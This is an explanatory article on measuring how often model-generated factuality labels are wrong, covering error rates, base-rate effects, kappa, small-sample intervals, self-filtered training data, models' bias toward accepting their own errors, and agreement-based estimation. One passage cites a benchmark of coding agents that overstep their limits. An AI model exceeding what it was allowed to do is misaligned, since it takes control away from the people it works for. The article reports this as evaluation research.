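# Estimating error rates of model-generated labels used for training and evaluating factuality

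## What a label's error rate is and how it is measured

A model-generated factuality label is a verdict, such as "supported" or "false", that a language model assigns to a claim or an answer. Developers need to know which statements are false to train systems to state fewer falsehoods and to test whether they do. People can label the statements, but they are slow and must be paid, so developers often use a strong model instead. That model, together with its prompt and any search tool, is called the judge. Its verdicts are called reference labels when a developer treats them as the truth for training or scoring, and the judge's mistakes then affect whatever the developer builds or measures with them. An error rate is how often the labels differ from the truth. Most of the difficulty is that there are two such rates, and that estimating either requires first establishing whether at least some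 of the claims are true.

### From an answer to a label

Long answers mix true and false statements, so judges usually label each claim separately. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual routine, which is to extract short claims from the answer, retrieve evidence for each, and mark each as supported or unsupported by that evidence. In the paper's example, a model's text about England in the summer of 1215 includes the claim that Magna Carta was a pivotal moment in Western political and legal history. The search results include a passage about the charter of liberties that King John granted on June 15, 1215, and the claim is labeled "supported".

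This takes many steps. Rajendhran and colleagues started from an older pipeline, *VERISCORE* (2024). By their count, it extracts 23 claims from an average answer of 14 sentences, and labelling them takes about 60 calls to models and search tools and about 100 seconds. A mistake at any step can make the label wrong. *VERISCORE* gives the example of a still earlier tool that extracted "His notable film credits include The Game" from a biography without recording who "he" was. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that a true claim gets the same label as a false one if the search finds no support for it. After labelling, they also used a language model to remove claims that had nothing to do with the question, and that filter has error rates of its own.

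Some of these labels become training data. Rajendhran and colleagues trained a small model to imitate *VERISCORE*'s verdicts, and Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained detectors that flag invented names, dates and citations while a model is still writing. Other labels serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, or determine which of two answers a model should learn to prefer. Benchmarks for hallucination detectors also use automatic labels as answer keys, and *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) audits this practice. Labs use automatic labels to evaluate their own models too. For the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's o3 model listed the factual claims in each answer, checked them in batches of ten with a browsing tool, and marked each one true,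 false or unsure.

### Two ways to be wrong

Every claim is either true or false and, if we set aside "unsure" for now, the judge labels it one or the other, which gives four cells. The counts below are for 1,000 claims, 900 of them true, and a judge that labels 90% of true claims and 90% of false claims correctly.

| | Judge labels it true | Judge labels it false |
|---|---|---|
| Claim is true | correct: θ·q1 (810) | false alarm: θ·(1 − q1) (90) |
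| Claim is false | miss: (1 − θ)·(1 − q0) (10) | correct: (1 − θ)·q0 (90) |

A false alarm is a true claim labelled false, and a miss is a false claim labelled true. The base rate θ is the share of claims that are in fact true, here 0.9. The notation for the judge's behaviour follows *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). Sensitivity, q1, is the share of true claims that the judge labels true, and specificity, q0, is the share of false claims that it labels false. The false-alarm rate is 1 − q1 and the miss rate is 1 − q0. To estimate these rates, researchers collect a calibration sample of items that both humans and the judge have labelled, and count the judge's labels separately in each row of the table.

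Papers differ on which class they call positive. Lee and colleagues use "correct", whereas Valjakka and colleagues use "hallucinated", so their "false positive" is a false alarm, meaning correct content labelled as hallucinated. Anyone comparing figures across papers has to check which definition each paper uses and how it treats "unsure" labels. Obeso and colleagues count entities with insufficient information as hallucinated, which is reasonable for a detector but produces a false alarm when a detail is true but obscure.

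Youden's J puts the two rates into one number:

J = q1 + q0 − 1

A perfect judge has J = 1. A judge that labels everything true has q1 = 1 and q0 = 0, so J = 0 and its labels carry no information. As Lee and colleagues note, such a judge gives every model a perfect score. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) interpret J as the factor by which a judge, on average, multiplies the real difference between two models' shares of true claims. The judge in the table has J = 0.8, so on average it measures a real gap of ten points as eight.

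J weights false alarms and misses equally, which not every user will want. Someone cleaning a training set may care far more about missing falsehoods than about discarding true sentences.

### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Overall accuracy is the share of all labels that are right:

accuracy = θ·q1 + (1 − θ)·q0

For the judge in the table this comes to 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90, and a developer might reasonably feel safe with labels that are 90% accurate. But look down the column of claims labelled false. It holds 180 claims, and 90 of them are true. Half of the judge's accusations are wrong. The general formula, an application of Bayes' theorem, is

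share of "false" labels that are right = (1 − θ)·q0 / [(1 − θ)·q0 + θ·(1 − q1)]

The judge recognises false claims as well as true ones, but it mislabels more true claims because there are nine times as many of them. Its "true" labels are much more reliable than its "false" labels, with 810 of 820, or 98.8%, correct. The same labels could therefore work well for selecting true statements to train on but badly as examples of falsehood for a hallucination detector.

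In this table, the judge is fixed at q1 = q0 = 0.9 and only the data changes, which shows how much the results depend on the base rate. The last column gives Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement explained below.

| Base rate θ | Accuracy | "False" labels that are right | J | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 90% | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.70 | 90% | 79% | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 0.90 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 | 0.59 |
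| 0.99 | 90% | 8% | 0.80 | 0.14 |

Collot and colleagues report a real case from safety grading, where the rare class is a response that violates a policy. Their human-checked set held 1,000 responses, 83 of them violations. One judge caught 63 of the violations and wrongly flagged 133 harmless responses, so it was 85% accurate and 32% of its flags were correct. A second judge caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69, so it was 90% accurate and 41% of its flags were correct. The first judge nevertheless had the higher J, 0.61 to 0.49. A judge that never flagged anything would have been 91.7% accurate, more than either of them. Collot and colleagues conclude that the judge with the higher J is the right choice, which is fair for their purpose of comparing models. Someone who wants a clean collection of violations would still do better with the second judge, because more of its flags are correct.

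The problem grows as models improve, because better models state fewer falsehoods and θ gets closer to 1. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts how often the new model would misbehave in use by replaying past ChatGPT conversations and labelling the new responses automatically. OpenAI warns that such labels may be imprecise for rare behaviours. It did not treat an apparent rise in fabricated facts as a high risk, partly because the overall rate was very low and partly because the judge for that category has lower precision, meaning that a smaller share of its flags are correct. That reading may well be correct, but an imprecise judge is also weak evidence that fabrication did not rise.

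q1 and q0 depend on the claims being judged, even though they do not depend arithmetically on θ. A judge that rarely errs on the capitals of countries may err often on the dates of minor court cases, so applying rates measured on one sort of text to another means assuming that the rates are the same for both.

### Agreement beyond chance

Many studies report neither q1 nor q0 but how well the judge agrees with people. Raw agreement has the same weakness as accuracy. If 5% of claims are false and a judge labels every claim true, it agrees with accurate human labels on 95% of items without having looked at one. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

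κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Here Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label. In the example, the humans use the label "true" 95% of the time and the judge uses it 100% of the time, so Pe = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95. Observed agreement is also 0.95, so κ = 0.

For this reason, *Seeing Clearly without Training* (2026), a study of hallucination in models that interpret remote-sensing images, considers kappa typically more reliable than accuracy when one class is rare. Collot and colleagues object that the chance correction can pull kappa toward zero even for a judge that handles the rare class well. The table above supports both views. Kappa is zero for a judge that says "true" to everything, but it also falls from 0.80 to 0.14 for a judge whose error rates never change, so it is a poor basis for comparing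 judges tested on data with different base rates.

κ can fall below zero when labels are concentrated in a few categories. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, Gemini-3-Flash reached κ = 0.85 against human annotators on one kind of violation but −0.01 and −0.02 on two others. The study attributes the low values largely to the rarity of those two kinds. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on extracting legal reasoning from court decisions, reports κ = −0.11 for two annotators who gave the same rating 78.6% of the time, because nearly all their ratings were a 4 or a 5. Statisticians have known this effect as the kappa paradox since 1990.

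κ can fall well below raw agreement even when no category dominates. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a study with 80% raw agreement and κ = 0.59 as a case of one category dominating. But solving the formula for Pe gives about 0.51, which is roughly what evenly balanced labels produce with two categories. If the rating was yes-or-no, the ordinary correction for chance explains the drop from 0.80 to 0.59, rather than the paradox.

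### What a small human check can establish

Researchers estimate all these quantities from samples, often small ones. Obeso and colleagues asked a human annotator to label 50 entities independently, and the annotator matched the judge on 84% of them, that is, on 42. Another 50 entities would have given a somewhat different figure. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the underlying proportion:

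[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

In this formula p̂ is the observed share, n is the number of items, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The centre of the interval is close to the share one would get after adding two successes and two failures to the data, which pulls extreme results from small samples toward 50%. For 42 out of 50, the interval runs from 71% to 92%. At the lower end, the judge and the human would disagree on more than a quarter of the entities, and at the upper end on fewer than one in ten. With 500 items and the same 84%, the interval narrows to between 81% and 87%.

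Estimates of the separate error rates are less precise. A random sample of 50 claims with θ = 0.9 contains about five false ones, and specificity is estimated from those five alone. If the judge labels all five correctly, the textbook interval, p̂ ± 1.96 standard errors, has zero width, which implies that the judge catches every false claim. The Wilson interval runs from 57% to 100%, so the sample is compatible with a judge that misses four false claims in ten. Even the Wilson interval is somewhat too narrow when the claims come from only a few answers, because it assumes independent draws, and claims about one obscure person tend to be wrong together.

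A larger sample narrows the range but does not correct errors the judge makes consistently. A second run or a vote among several judges will remove some random errors, but systematic errors lean one way and recur on every run. Valjakka and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 as a judge on 300 answers written by Llama-3-8B. It made 110 false alarms and 1 miss with one prompt, and 20 false alarms and 13 misses with another that defined a wrong answer differently. A detector trained on labels from the first prompt would learn the judge's rule along with the facts. Random errors can also distort the measured share of true claims. The judge in the first table labels 82% of claims true when the real share is 90%. A calibration sample can correct this.

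All of these calculations treat the human label as correct, but people also make mistakes. In the study by Valjakka and colleagues, two annotators working from the same instructions agreed with κ = 0.81, which is high, but at least one of them was wrong on each item where they disagreed. OpenAI found that its web-connected grader for GPT-5 agreed with human checkers on 75% of claims. When staff inspected the disagreements, they found that the grader tended to correctly identify more factual errors than the humans did, so its true error rate may have been well below 25%. However, staff inspected only the disagreements, so a false claim that both the grader and the human accepted would have counted as a success.

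## Training data filtered by the model's own judgement

Developers often have a model check its own answers or labels and discard those that fail. This is called self-evaluation, and it requires only another call to the model. A 2025 experiment seems to support it strongly. Models trained on text they had filtered by their own judgement became more factual than models trained on text filtered against documents, even though the self-filtered text contained more unsupported claims.

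### The experiment

In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), researchers at the University of Washington and Stanford University studied which text to fine-tune a model on so that it hallucinates less. They used three open models of about seven billion parameters (Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B) and tested biographies, plot summaries and explanations of medical terms. For each subject, they had a Wikipedia text and ten texts written by the model itself. They split the texts into short claims, filtered the claims, and used another model to merge the remaining ones into a paragraph. If no claims remained, they used a refusal to answer instead.

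The external filter was MiniCheck, a small fact-checking model, which kept the claims it classified as probably supported by the Wikipedia text. The internal filter was a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activations to predict whether the claim the model is processing is supported. Because the length of a text affects how factual it is, the researchers cut every version of a training text to the same number of claims. As a control, they trained models on claims picked at random.

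Each trained model then wrote about subjects not covered in its training, and MiniCheck scored the output against Wikipedia. The first column below gives the percentage of claims in the self-filtered training text that MiniCheck found supported. For externally filtered text, this is 100% by definition. The other columns give the percentage of supported claims in the models' output.

| Writing and model | Support for self-filtered text | No fine-tuning | Wikipedia text | Own text, random filter | Own text, external filter | Own text, self-filter |
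|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, Mistral | 85.6 | 29.6 | 54.9 | 53.4 | 69.5 | 76.6 |
| Biographies, Llama-2 | 79.2 | 31.6 | 32.9 | 42.2 | 60.5 | 65.9 |
| Biographies, Gemma | 85.1 | 25.5 | 36.2 | 43.3 | 57.8 | 62.1 |
| Plots, Mistral | 84.2 | 13.6 | 34.4 | 52.1 | 67.5 | 70.9 |
| Plots, Llama-2 | 72.8 | 47.4 | 25.8 | 50.5 | 59.1 | 59.2 |
| Plots, Gemma | 63.5 | 28.7 | 21.4 | 34.5 | 50.9 | 52.3 |
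| Medical, Mistral | 79.8 | 34.6 | 56.8 | 41.1 | 60.9 | 68.8 |
| Medical, Llama-2 | 75.5 | 33.2 | 48.9 | 41.2 | 57.9 | 65.1 |
| Medical, Gemma | 76.9 | 43.6 | 44.1 | 47.9 | 54.6 | 60.7 |

The self-filter scores highest in all nine rows. Its lead over the external filter ranges from zero (plots, Llama-2) to about eight points. Wikipedia text does worse than both filters in every row, and on plots it leaves two of the three models less factual than before.

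Part of the improvement has little to do with truth. Mistral's biographies gained 47 points, but random selection alone produced 24 of those. The fine-tuned models also write much less. Mistral went from 63 claims per biography to about 10, and its refusal rate rose from 1% to 29%.

### Does familiarity explain the result?

The researchers' explanation is that training a model on true but unfamiliar claims may teach it to make claims beyond its knowledge. Text the model generates itself stays closer to its knowledge, and the probe removes the claims the model is least sure of.

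A test on the Wikipedia text supports this well. The researchers assume every claim in that text is true, so filtering it with the probe could not make it more accurate, but filtering still raised Mistral's score from 54.9% to 66.9% on biographies and from 34.4% to 64.8% on plots. The comparison is imperfect because the unfiltered version used the first claims of each article, while the filtered version used those with the highest probe scores. *Winning Big with Small Models* (2025), a study of systems that answer questions about products, provides independent support. Training Llama-3 on its own answers reduced hallucination about as much as training it on answers from GPT-4o, a stronger model, and an analysis of how predictable the training text was to the model also pointed to familiarity as the explanation.

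The claims kept by the self-filter were also vaguer than those kept by the external filter, which makes familiarity a less convincing explanation for the self-filter's better results. Among claims about George Washington on which the two filters disagreed, the probe accepted "His mother remarried" and MiniCheck accepted "Washington was born at Popes Creek Landing". Equalising the number of claims does not control for this difference in detail. A model that learns to write vaguely will make fewer mistakes, whether or not the subject is familiar. Two annotators rated 100 biographies by the self-filtered Mistral model for detail and gave the top mark to 37% of those that were not refusals. An example of low detail was "Kurt Eberhard came to prominence".

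To test familiarity, the researchers sorted subjects by how often they appear in a large collection of web text. For Mistral's biographies, the self-filter's advantage was about three times as large for the rarest quarter of people as for the most common quarter. For the medical texts, the advantage was roughly the same across the quarters. But vagueness would also help most with obscure people, so this test cannot separate the two explanations.

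Trivia questions come closer to separating the effects of familiarity and vagueness, since a one-fact answer leaves little room to be vague. On these questions, the self-filter lost its lead. Mistral scored 71.0% with it and 72.9% with the external filter, and Llama-2 scored 64.8% and 65.8%. The models' own answers were still far better training data than the reference answers, which gave Mistral 44.2%. So familiarity probably explains why training on a model's own text works better than training on Wikipedia, while much of the self-filter's further advantage may come from vagueness.

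The term "own judgement" also applies only loosely, because the researchers did not ask the models whether the claims were true. They trained each probe to predict MiniCheck's verdict from the model's activations, using MiniCheck's labels for 150 to 250 other subjects. The method therefore still needs labels from an outside source to train the probes.

MiniCheck's errors matter too, because it both filtered the text and scored the finished models. On about 3,000 biography claims with human labels, 57% of them true, it was 83.1% accurate. If it is equally accurate on true and false claims, about 87% of the claims it accepts in such a set are true. The researchers kept its highest-scoring claims, which probably raises that figure, but "100% factual" still means only that MiniCheck accepted every claim. It also wrongly rejects some true claims, especially vague ones, which the probe favours.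 The real gap in accuracy between the two training sets is therefore probably smaller than the gap in the table.

Label accuracy clearly helped, since the external filter beat random selection by 7 to 20 points in every row. But a developer who gains the last few points of accuracy by replacing familiar claims with unfamiliar ones may end up with a less factual model. Training data is better judged by how the trained model performs on new subjects, counting both its errors and how much detail it gives. When labels are used to score a model, accuracy can't be traded away like this, because every wrong label directly affects the score.

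### How well models detect their own errors

The more common form of self-evaluation is to ask the model whether its answer is true. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, developed this method at Anthropic with models of up to 52 billion parameters. A model answered a question, then was shown its answer and chose between "True" and "False". The probability it gave to "True" served as its confidence. Answers that scored above 50% were right much more often than answers in general, and the difference grew with model size. Without worked examples in the prompt, though, the scores clustered near 50% and poorly matched how often the answers were right. The models also tended to rate their own answers as more plausible, and models of every size were better at sorting smaller models' answers into right and wrong.

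Newer models have the same weakness. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 27B on 7,227 trivia questions, of which the model answered 75.5% correctly. When shown its own answers, it confirmed 98% of the right ones and 68% of the wrong ones. It was better at spotting wrong answers that the researchers supplied, even plausible ones.

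Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, measured this bias directly with six small open models that answer questions about medical images. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. After adjustment for how lenient each model was and how convincing its errors were, each model's odds of accepting its own errors were 2.3 to 8.5 times its odds of accepting other models' errors. Hiding the first answer and asking again did not solve the problem, because the new answer repeated the original error, or was compatible with it, in 79% of cases.

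Stronger models are better at checking facts, but the best evidence on them comes from errors they did not make. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found that GPT 5.4 was better at checking basketball scores from around 2013 than at recalling them. It produced the right score half the time, but accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. The researchers had supplied the incorrect scores, though, and Gemma's results suggest that models find it harder to reject their own mistakes. More reasoning did not improve checking overall, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both true and false statements. Models can also fail to reject outdated facts. When Davidson and colleagues taught open models a fact and then its replacement, the models gave the new answer but still confirmed the old one as well.

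How well a model judges its own answers also depends on the material. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) measures this with AUROC, the probability that a right answer gets a higher confidence score than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. Self-checks by a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 0.886 on a set of difficult reasoning questions but only 0.667 on questions about common misconceptions, where the model is likely to rate the wrong answer as correct. Obeso and colleagues found a similar drop from short answers (0.81 to 0.89) to long texts (0.58 to 0.68), which is discouraging for factuality training because it mostly involves long texts. The prompt matters too. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025), the older GPT-3.5 Turbo detected 58.2% of its hallucinations when it reasoned step by step and 21.9% when it did not.

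In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), 20 models judged answers that included their own. Eight favoured their own answers, nine were biased against them and three showed almost no bias. A model's general skill is a poor predictor of its bias towards or against its own answers. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) found that larger models were more accurate judges overall, but their accuracy fell most when their own answer was the wrong one.

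Retrieval makes a large difference, at least for specialised facts. *CLAIMGATE* (2026) tests a system that checks spoken legal and clinical claims against retrieved documents. On 141 test claims, it was right 80.1% of the time and committed to a wrong verdict 5 times. Without retrieval, the same model committed to a wrong verdict 20 times and was 20.6 percentage points less accurate. These were other people's claims, so the test does not measure self-evaluation, but retrieval should help there too because it supplies information the model lacked when it made the mistake. Checking with a different model may also help if the two models make different errors.

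### What a self-check adds

Suppose a share a of the labels is right before the check, and the check passes right labels at rate s1 and wrong labels at rate s0. Right labels that pass make up a·s1 of the original set, and wrong labels that pass make up (1 − a)·s0. So

accuracy after filtering = a·s1 / (a·s1 + (1 − a)·s0)

The same result is easier to see in odds, meaning the number of right labels for each wrong one:

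odds after filtering = odds before × (s1 / s0)

For a given initial accuracy a, the accuracy after filtering depends on the ratio of s1, the share of correct labels that pass the check, to s0, the share of incorrect labels that pass. If the two shares are equal, filtering shrinks the dataset without making it more accurate. Gemma's trivia answers give a = 0.755, s1 = 0.98 and s0 = 0.68, a ratio of 1.44. Filtering would discard about 9% of the answers and raise accuracy from 75.5% to 81.6%, so nearly one in five of the remaining answers would still be wrong.

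The gain also differs between "true" and "false" labels. In the earlier example, half of the judge's "false" labels were wrong, and a self-check with Gemma's ratio would raise the accuracy of those labels only from 50% to 59%. A second check would multiply the odds by the same ratio again only if its errors were independent of the first check's. Jin and colleagues found repeated errors, which suggests that they often would not be.

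A developer who runs such a filter sees how many labels pass, and a high pass rate looks reassuring. These two invented cases have the same one:

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Labels right before the check (a) | 85% | 95% |
| Right labels that pass (s1) | 95% | 92% |
| Wrong labels that pass (s0) | 60% | 47% |
| Pass rate | 89.75% | 89.75% |
| Labels right among those passed | 90.0% | 97.4% |
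| Labels wrong among those rejected | 58.5% | 25.9% |

One in 10 kept labels is wrong in case A, compared with about one in 38 in case B. The pass rate, a·s1 + (1 − a)·s0, depends on three unknowns, so the developer cannot tell from it which case applies. A check that passed labels at random could also have a pass rate of 89.75%.

A small human check can distinguish case A from case B. Suppose people examine 100 passed labels and 100 rejected ones. They would expect to find about 10 wrong labels among the passed and 59 among the rejected in case A, and about 3 and 26 in case B. The 95% Wilson intervals for the error rate of passed labels overlap, at 6% to 17% in case A and 1% to 8% in case B. The intervals for rejected labels do not overlap, at 49% to 68% and 18% to 35%, so the rejected labels are worth keeping, although developers might otherwise throw them away. To estimate the error rate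 of the labels they will actually use more precisely, developers need a larger sample of passed labels. With 400, the intervals separate, at about 7% to 13% and 1% to 5%.

The two samples also recover the original accuracy:

a = pass rate × share right among passed + (1 − pass rate) × share right among rejected

Dividing the first of those two terms by a gives s1. The wrong labels give s0 in the same way.

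### Which items remain

The formula treats all labels alike, but a check usually passes some kinds of item more often than others. *CasualSynth* (2026), a paper on generating synthetic data, gives the general rule that after filtering, each kind's share of the data is proportional to its original share multiplied by its pass rate. The mix therefore stays the same only if every kind passes equally often. Language models fail more often on rare or counter-intuitive cases, and discarding the failures removes those cases from the data.

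Suppose 800 of 1,000 labels concern easy claims, and 95% of these labels are right. The other 200 concern hard claims, and 60% of them are right. The model's check passes 95% of the right labels on easy claims but only 70% of those on hard claims, where the model's confidence is lower. It passes 60% of wrong labels in both groups. It keeps 746 easy items and 132 hard ones, so the hard share falls from 20% to 15%. Overall accuracy rises from 88.0% to 91.8%. It would have risen to only 90.2% if the mix had stayed the same, so about 1.6 of the 3.8 points gained come from the smaller share of hard claims.

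In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, the probe for Llama-2 rejected every claim in the Wikipedia biographies, which left nothing to train on. The researchers also worry that a model which knows less about people of a certain gender or race might learn to refuse to write about them. A milder form of selection may be present in their medical results. The self-filtered Mistral model refused 18% of requests and the externally filtered one refused 3%, although the 18% figure varied widely between runs. If the refusals were for the harder terms and were not counted in the score, they would explain some of the self-filtered model's eight-point lead.

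Repeated rounds can make the narrowing worse. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) states that when a model trains mainly on its own output with no outside signal, rare patterns become scarcer and errors reinforce themselves, though mixing in real data at each round can limit the damage. A filter may supply some of the missing signal. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) finds in a theoretical analysis that retraining on filtered data can improve a model, depending on the amount of data and the verifier's bias and selectivity. A model that accepts most of its own errors is a biased verifier in this sense.

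Hard items can be worth keeping even when more of their labels are wrong. *SPARQ* (2025), a study of synthetic reasoning problems, found that problems a solver model got right less often were more likely to be invalid, yet training on them did not reduce performance. A filter that selected only for accuracy would have removed many of them. For safety-critical uses, *CasualSynth* instead prefers a narrower set of verified examples to a complete set with errors.

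Losing hard questions to the filter is harder to defend in a benchmark than in training data, because the benchmark then overstates how factual a model is. Developers can check for this by recording the filter's pass rate for each topic and difficulty level, and by having people label a sample of the rejected items from the groups with the lowest pass rates.

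## RewardBench 2 and agreement between models

A model that checks its own labels tends to repeat its mistakes. One remedy is to have a different model check them and keep only the labels on which the two agree. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used this method to label the answers in a factuality test. It is a benchmark for reward models, which score a language model's answers so that developers can train it to give higher-scoring ones. The accuracy of the labels depends on how often the two models make the same mistake, which cannot be determined from their rate of agreement.

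### How two models labelled the answers

The factuality test has 475 items. Each pairs a question that a real user asked a chatbot with four answers, one labelled accurate and three inaccurate. A reward model passes an item if it gives the answer labelled accurate the highest score, so random guessing would score 25% on average. Nine language models wrote the answers, in some cases under instructions to include subtle factual errors. One answer labelled inaccurate, about cricket, mentions a "bat-smacking bonus" for sixes in Test matches.

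According to the paper's appendix, GPT-4o first sorted the answers into accurate and inaccurate, and the researchers built sets of four from them. Claude Sonnet 3.7 then picked the most accurate answer in each set. The researchers dropped about 30% of the sets because Claude's pick differed from the answer GPT-4o had labelled accurate. The main text describes a stricter procedure, in which both models judge every answer independently and an answer gets a label only if they agree.

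The difference matters because picking the best of four answers is a relative judgement, which does not test whether the best answer is free of errors or whether the other three contain any. If GPT-4o wrongly rejected an accurate answer, the set still passes whenever Claude prefers the other accurate one.

Malik and colleagues spot-checked some examples and verified every maths and safety item by hand, but they give no error rate for the sets they kept. The indirect evidence is mixed. According to the appendix, every item was included because Claude had already picked the answer labelled accurate, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet later scored 73.3% on the finished test. Some of the shortfall may come from the prompt. The researchers tried two formats and reported the better result, and in one format the model rates each answer separately and gets only partial credit for ties. Even so, a check that gives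 a different result on roughly a quarter of the items is a weak guarantee that the labels are correct.

Across 113 reward models, scores on the factuality test predicted how well a model picked good answers on other benchmarks, and did so better than scores on any other part of RewardBench 2. The labels therefore carry real information, though the correlation would have survived a moderate number of wrong ones. Reward models also scored lowest on items whose rejected answers all came from models that were not instructed to make errors. Malik and colleagues take this to mean that reward models are good at spotting deliberate errors. Wrong labels could produce the same pattern, because a rejected answer is more likely to contain an error if the model was instructed to make one.

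The agreement rate seems to offer another way to estimate the error. Suppose each set has one best answer, which GPT-4o identifies with probability a and Claude with probability b. Suppose also that they err independently and that their wrong picks are spread evenly over the other three answers. Then

agreement = a·b + (1 − a)(1 − b)/3

If a = b = 0.83, agreement would be 0.70, the observed value, and shared mistakes would contribute less than 0.01 to that total. About 1.4% of the kept sets would then have the wrong answer on top, or fewer if the models' accuracies were unequal. But this estimate assumes that the models err independently, as does the standard method for estimating error rates without human labels.

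### Estimating error rates from agreement

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) developed the method for patient records, where observers make mistakes and the true answer may be unavailable. The idea is that a labeller who often disagrees with the others is probably the one making mistakes. The model treats the truth of each claim as unknown and gives every judge its own sensitivity, q1, and specificity, q0. An expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm alternates between estimating the judges' rates from the probable truth and estimating the truth from those rates.

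For each claim, let t be the current probability that it is true. A simple starting value is the share of judges that label it true. For each judge, let r be 1 if it labels the claim true and 0 if it labels it false. The maximisation step works out each judge's rates as if t were a human label, with sums over all claims:

q1 = Σ t·r / Σ t

q0 = Σ (1 − t)(1 − r) / Σ (1 − t)

θ = the average of t

The expectation step uses these rates to update t for every claim:

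A = θ × the product over judges of q1 (for a "true" label) or 1 − q1 (for a "false" label)

B = (1 − θ) × the product over judges of 1 − q0 (for a "true" label) or q0 (for a "false" label)

t = A / (A + B)

The steps repeat until the rates stop changing. *SkillAggregation* (2024) gives a version for language-model judges that leaves out θ, which amounts to assuming that half the claims are true.

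Suppose three judges are right on 91%, 89% and 86% of claims, whether the claims are true or false, and half the claims are true. The first two label a claim true and the third labels it false. Without the factor of one half, which cancels, A is 0.91 × 0.89 × 0.14 and B is 0.09 × 0.11 × 0.86, so t = 0.93. In the next maximisation step, the claim counts as 0.93 of a true claim, and the third judge's label counts as 0.93 of a false alarm.

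Independence enters where the algorithm multiplies the judges' rates together. The judges' labels may be related, because all of them respond to the truth. But once the truth is fixed, a mistake by one judge must not make a mistake by another more likely:

P(all labels | truth) = product over judges of P(label | truth)

*Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) defends this assumption for crowd workers because they generally do not know each other and work in different places. It is much harder to defend for language models. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops it because models share training text, benchmarks, synthetic data and alignment procedures, and finds that the labels can then only bound the quantities of interest.

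### Three judges, worked by hand

A simple case shows both how the method works and how it fails. Half the claims are true, and each judge is equally accurate on true and false ones. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong. If c = 2·accuracy − 1, which in this case equals Youden's J, then for judges i and j

2·agreement − 1 = c_i·c_j

Three judges form three pairs, which give three equations for three unknowns. *Fast and Three-rious* (2020) uses such triplets to estimate the accuracy of automatic labelling rules. Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 82% of claims, judges 1 and 3 on 80%, and judges 2 and 3 on 78%. The three products are then 0.64, 0.60 and 0.56, so

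c_1² = 0.64 × 0.60 / 0.56 = 0.686

and c_1 = 0.83, which makes judge 1 about 91% accurate. The same calculation gives about 89% for judge 2 and 86% for judge 3. Nobody has had to label a single claim by hand. Two judges would give only one equation for two unknowns, so Malik and colleagues could not have applied this method to GPT-4o and Claude alone.

The equations have a second solution in which every c is negative, because three judges that are nearly always wrong agree as often as three that are nearly always right. Users of the method must therefore assume that J is above zero. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) makes the same assumption in a model for repeated verdicts from one judge, and notes that it is weaker than the one majority voting requires. The smallest model tested there accepted 78.6% of the items it should have rejected,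 yet its J was about 0.09. Taking the majority of its verdicts would get most of those items wrong, however many times one asked.

Now add claims, half of them true, on which all three judges are wrong together, until these make up 10% of the enlarged set. Because the judges agree on every added claim, the three agreement rates rise to 83.8%, 82.0% and 80.2%. The equations then give:

| | Accuracy before | Estimated accuracy after | True accuracy after |
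|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 91.4% | 92.3% | 82.3% |
| Judge 2 | 88.6% | 89.9% | 79.8% |
| Judge 3 | 86.2% | 87.8% | 77.6% |

The method rates all three judges as better even though all three have become worse. It estimates that a unanimous label has a 99.9% chance of being right, but the true figure is 86%. The user can't detect the error from a poor fit, because the method's three equations with three unknowns have an exact solution.

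### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from the Helm leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third expected from random choices among the wrong answers. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choices. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did accurate models, even when their makers and architectures differed. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the overlap between accurate models, since both would be marked wrong for giving the same right answer.

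Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key and scored the other models against it. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because mistakes they shared with it counted as correct. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own family. The same bias may affect scores on RewardBench 2, where GPT-4o and an earlier Claude model wrote some of the answers.

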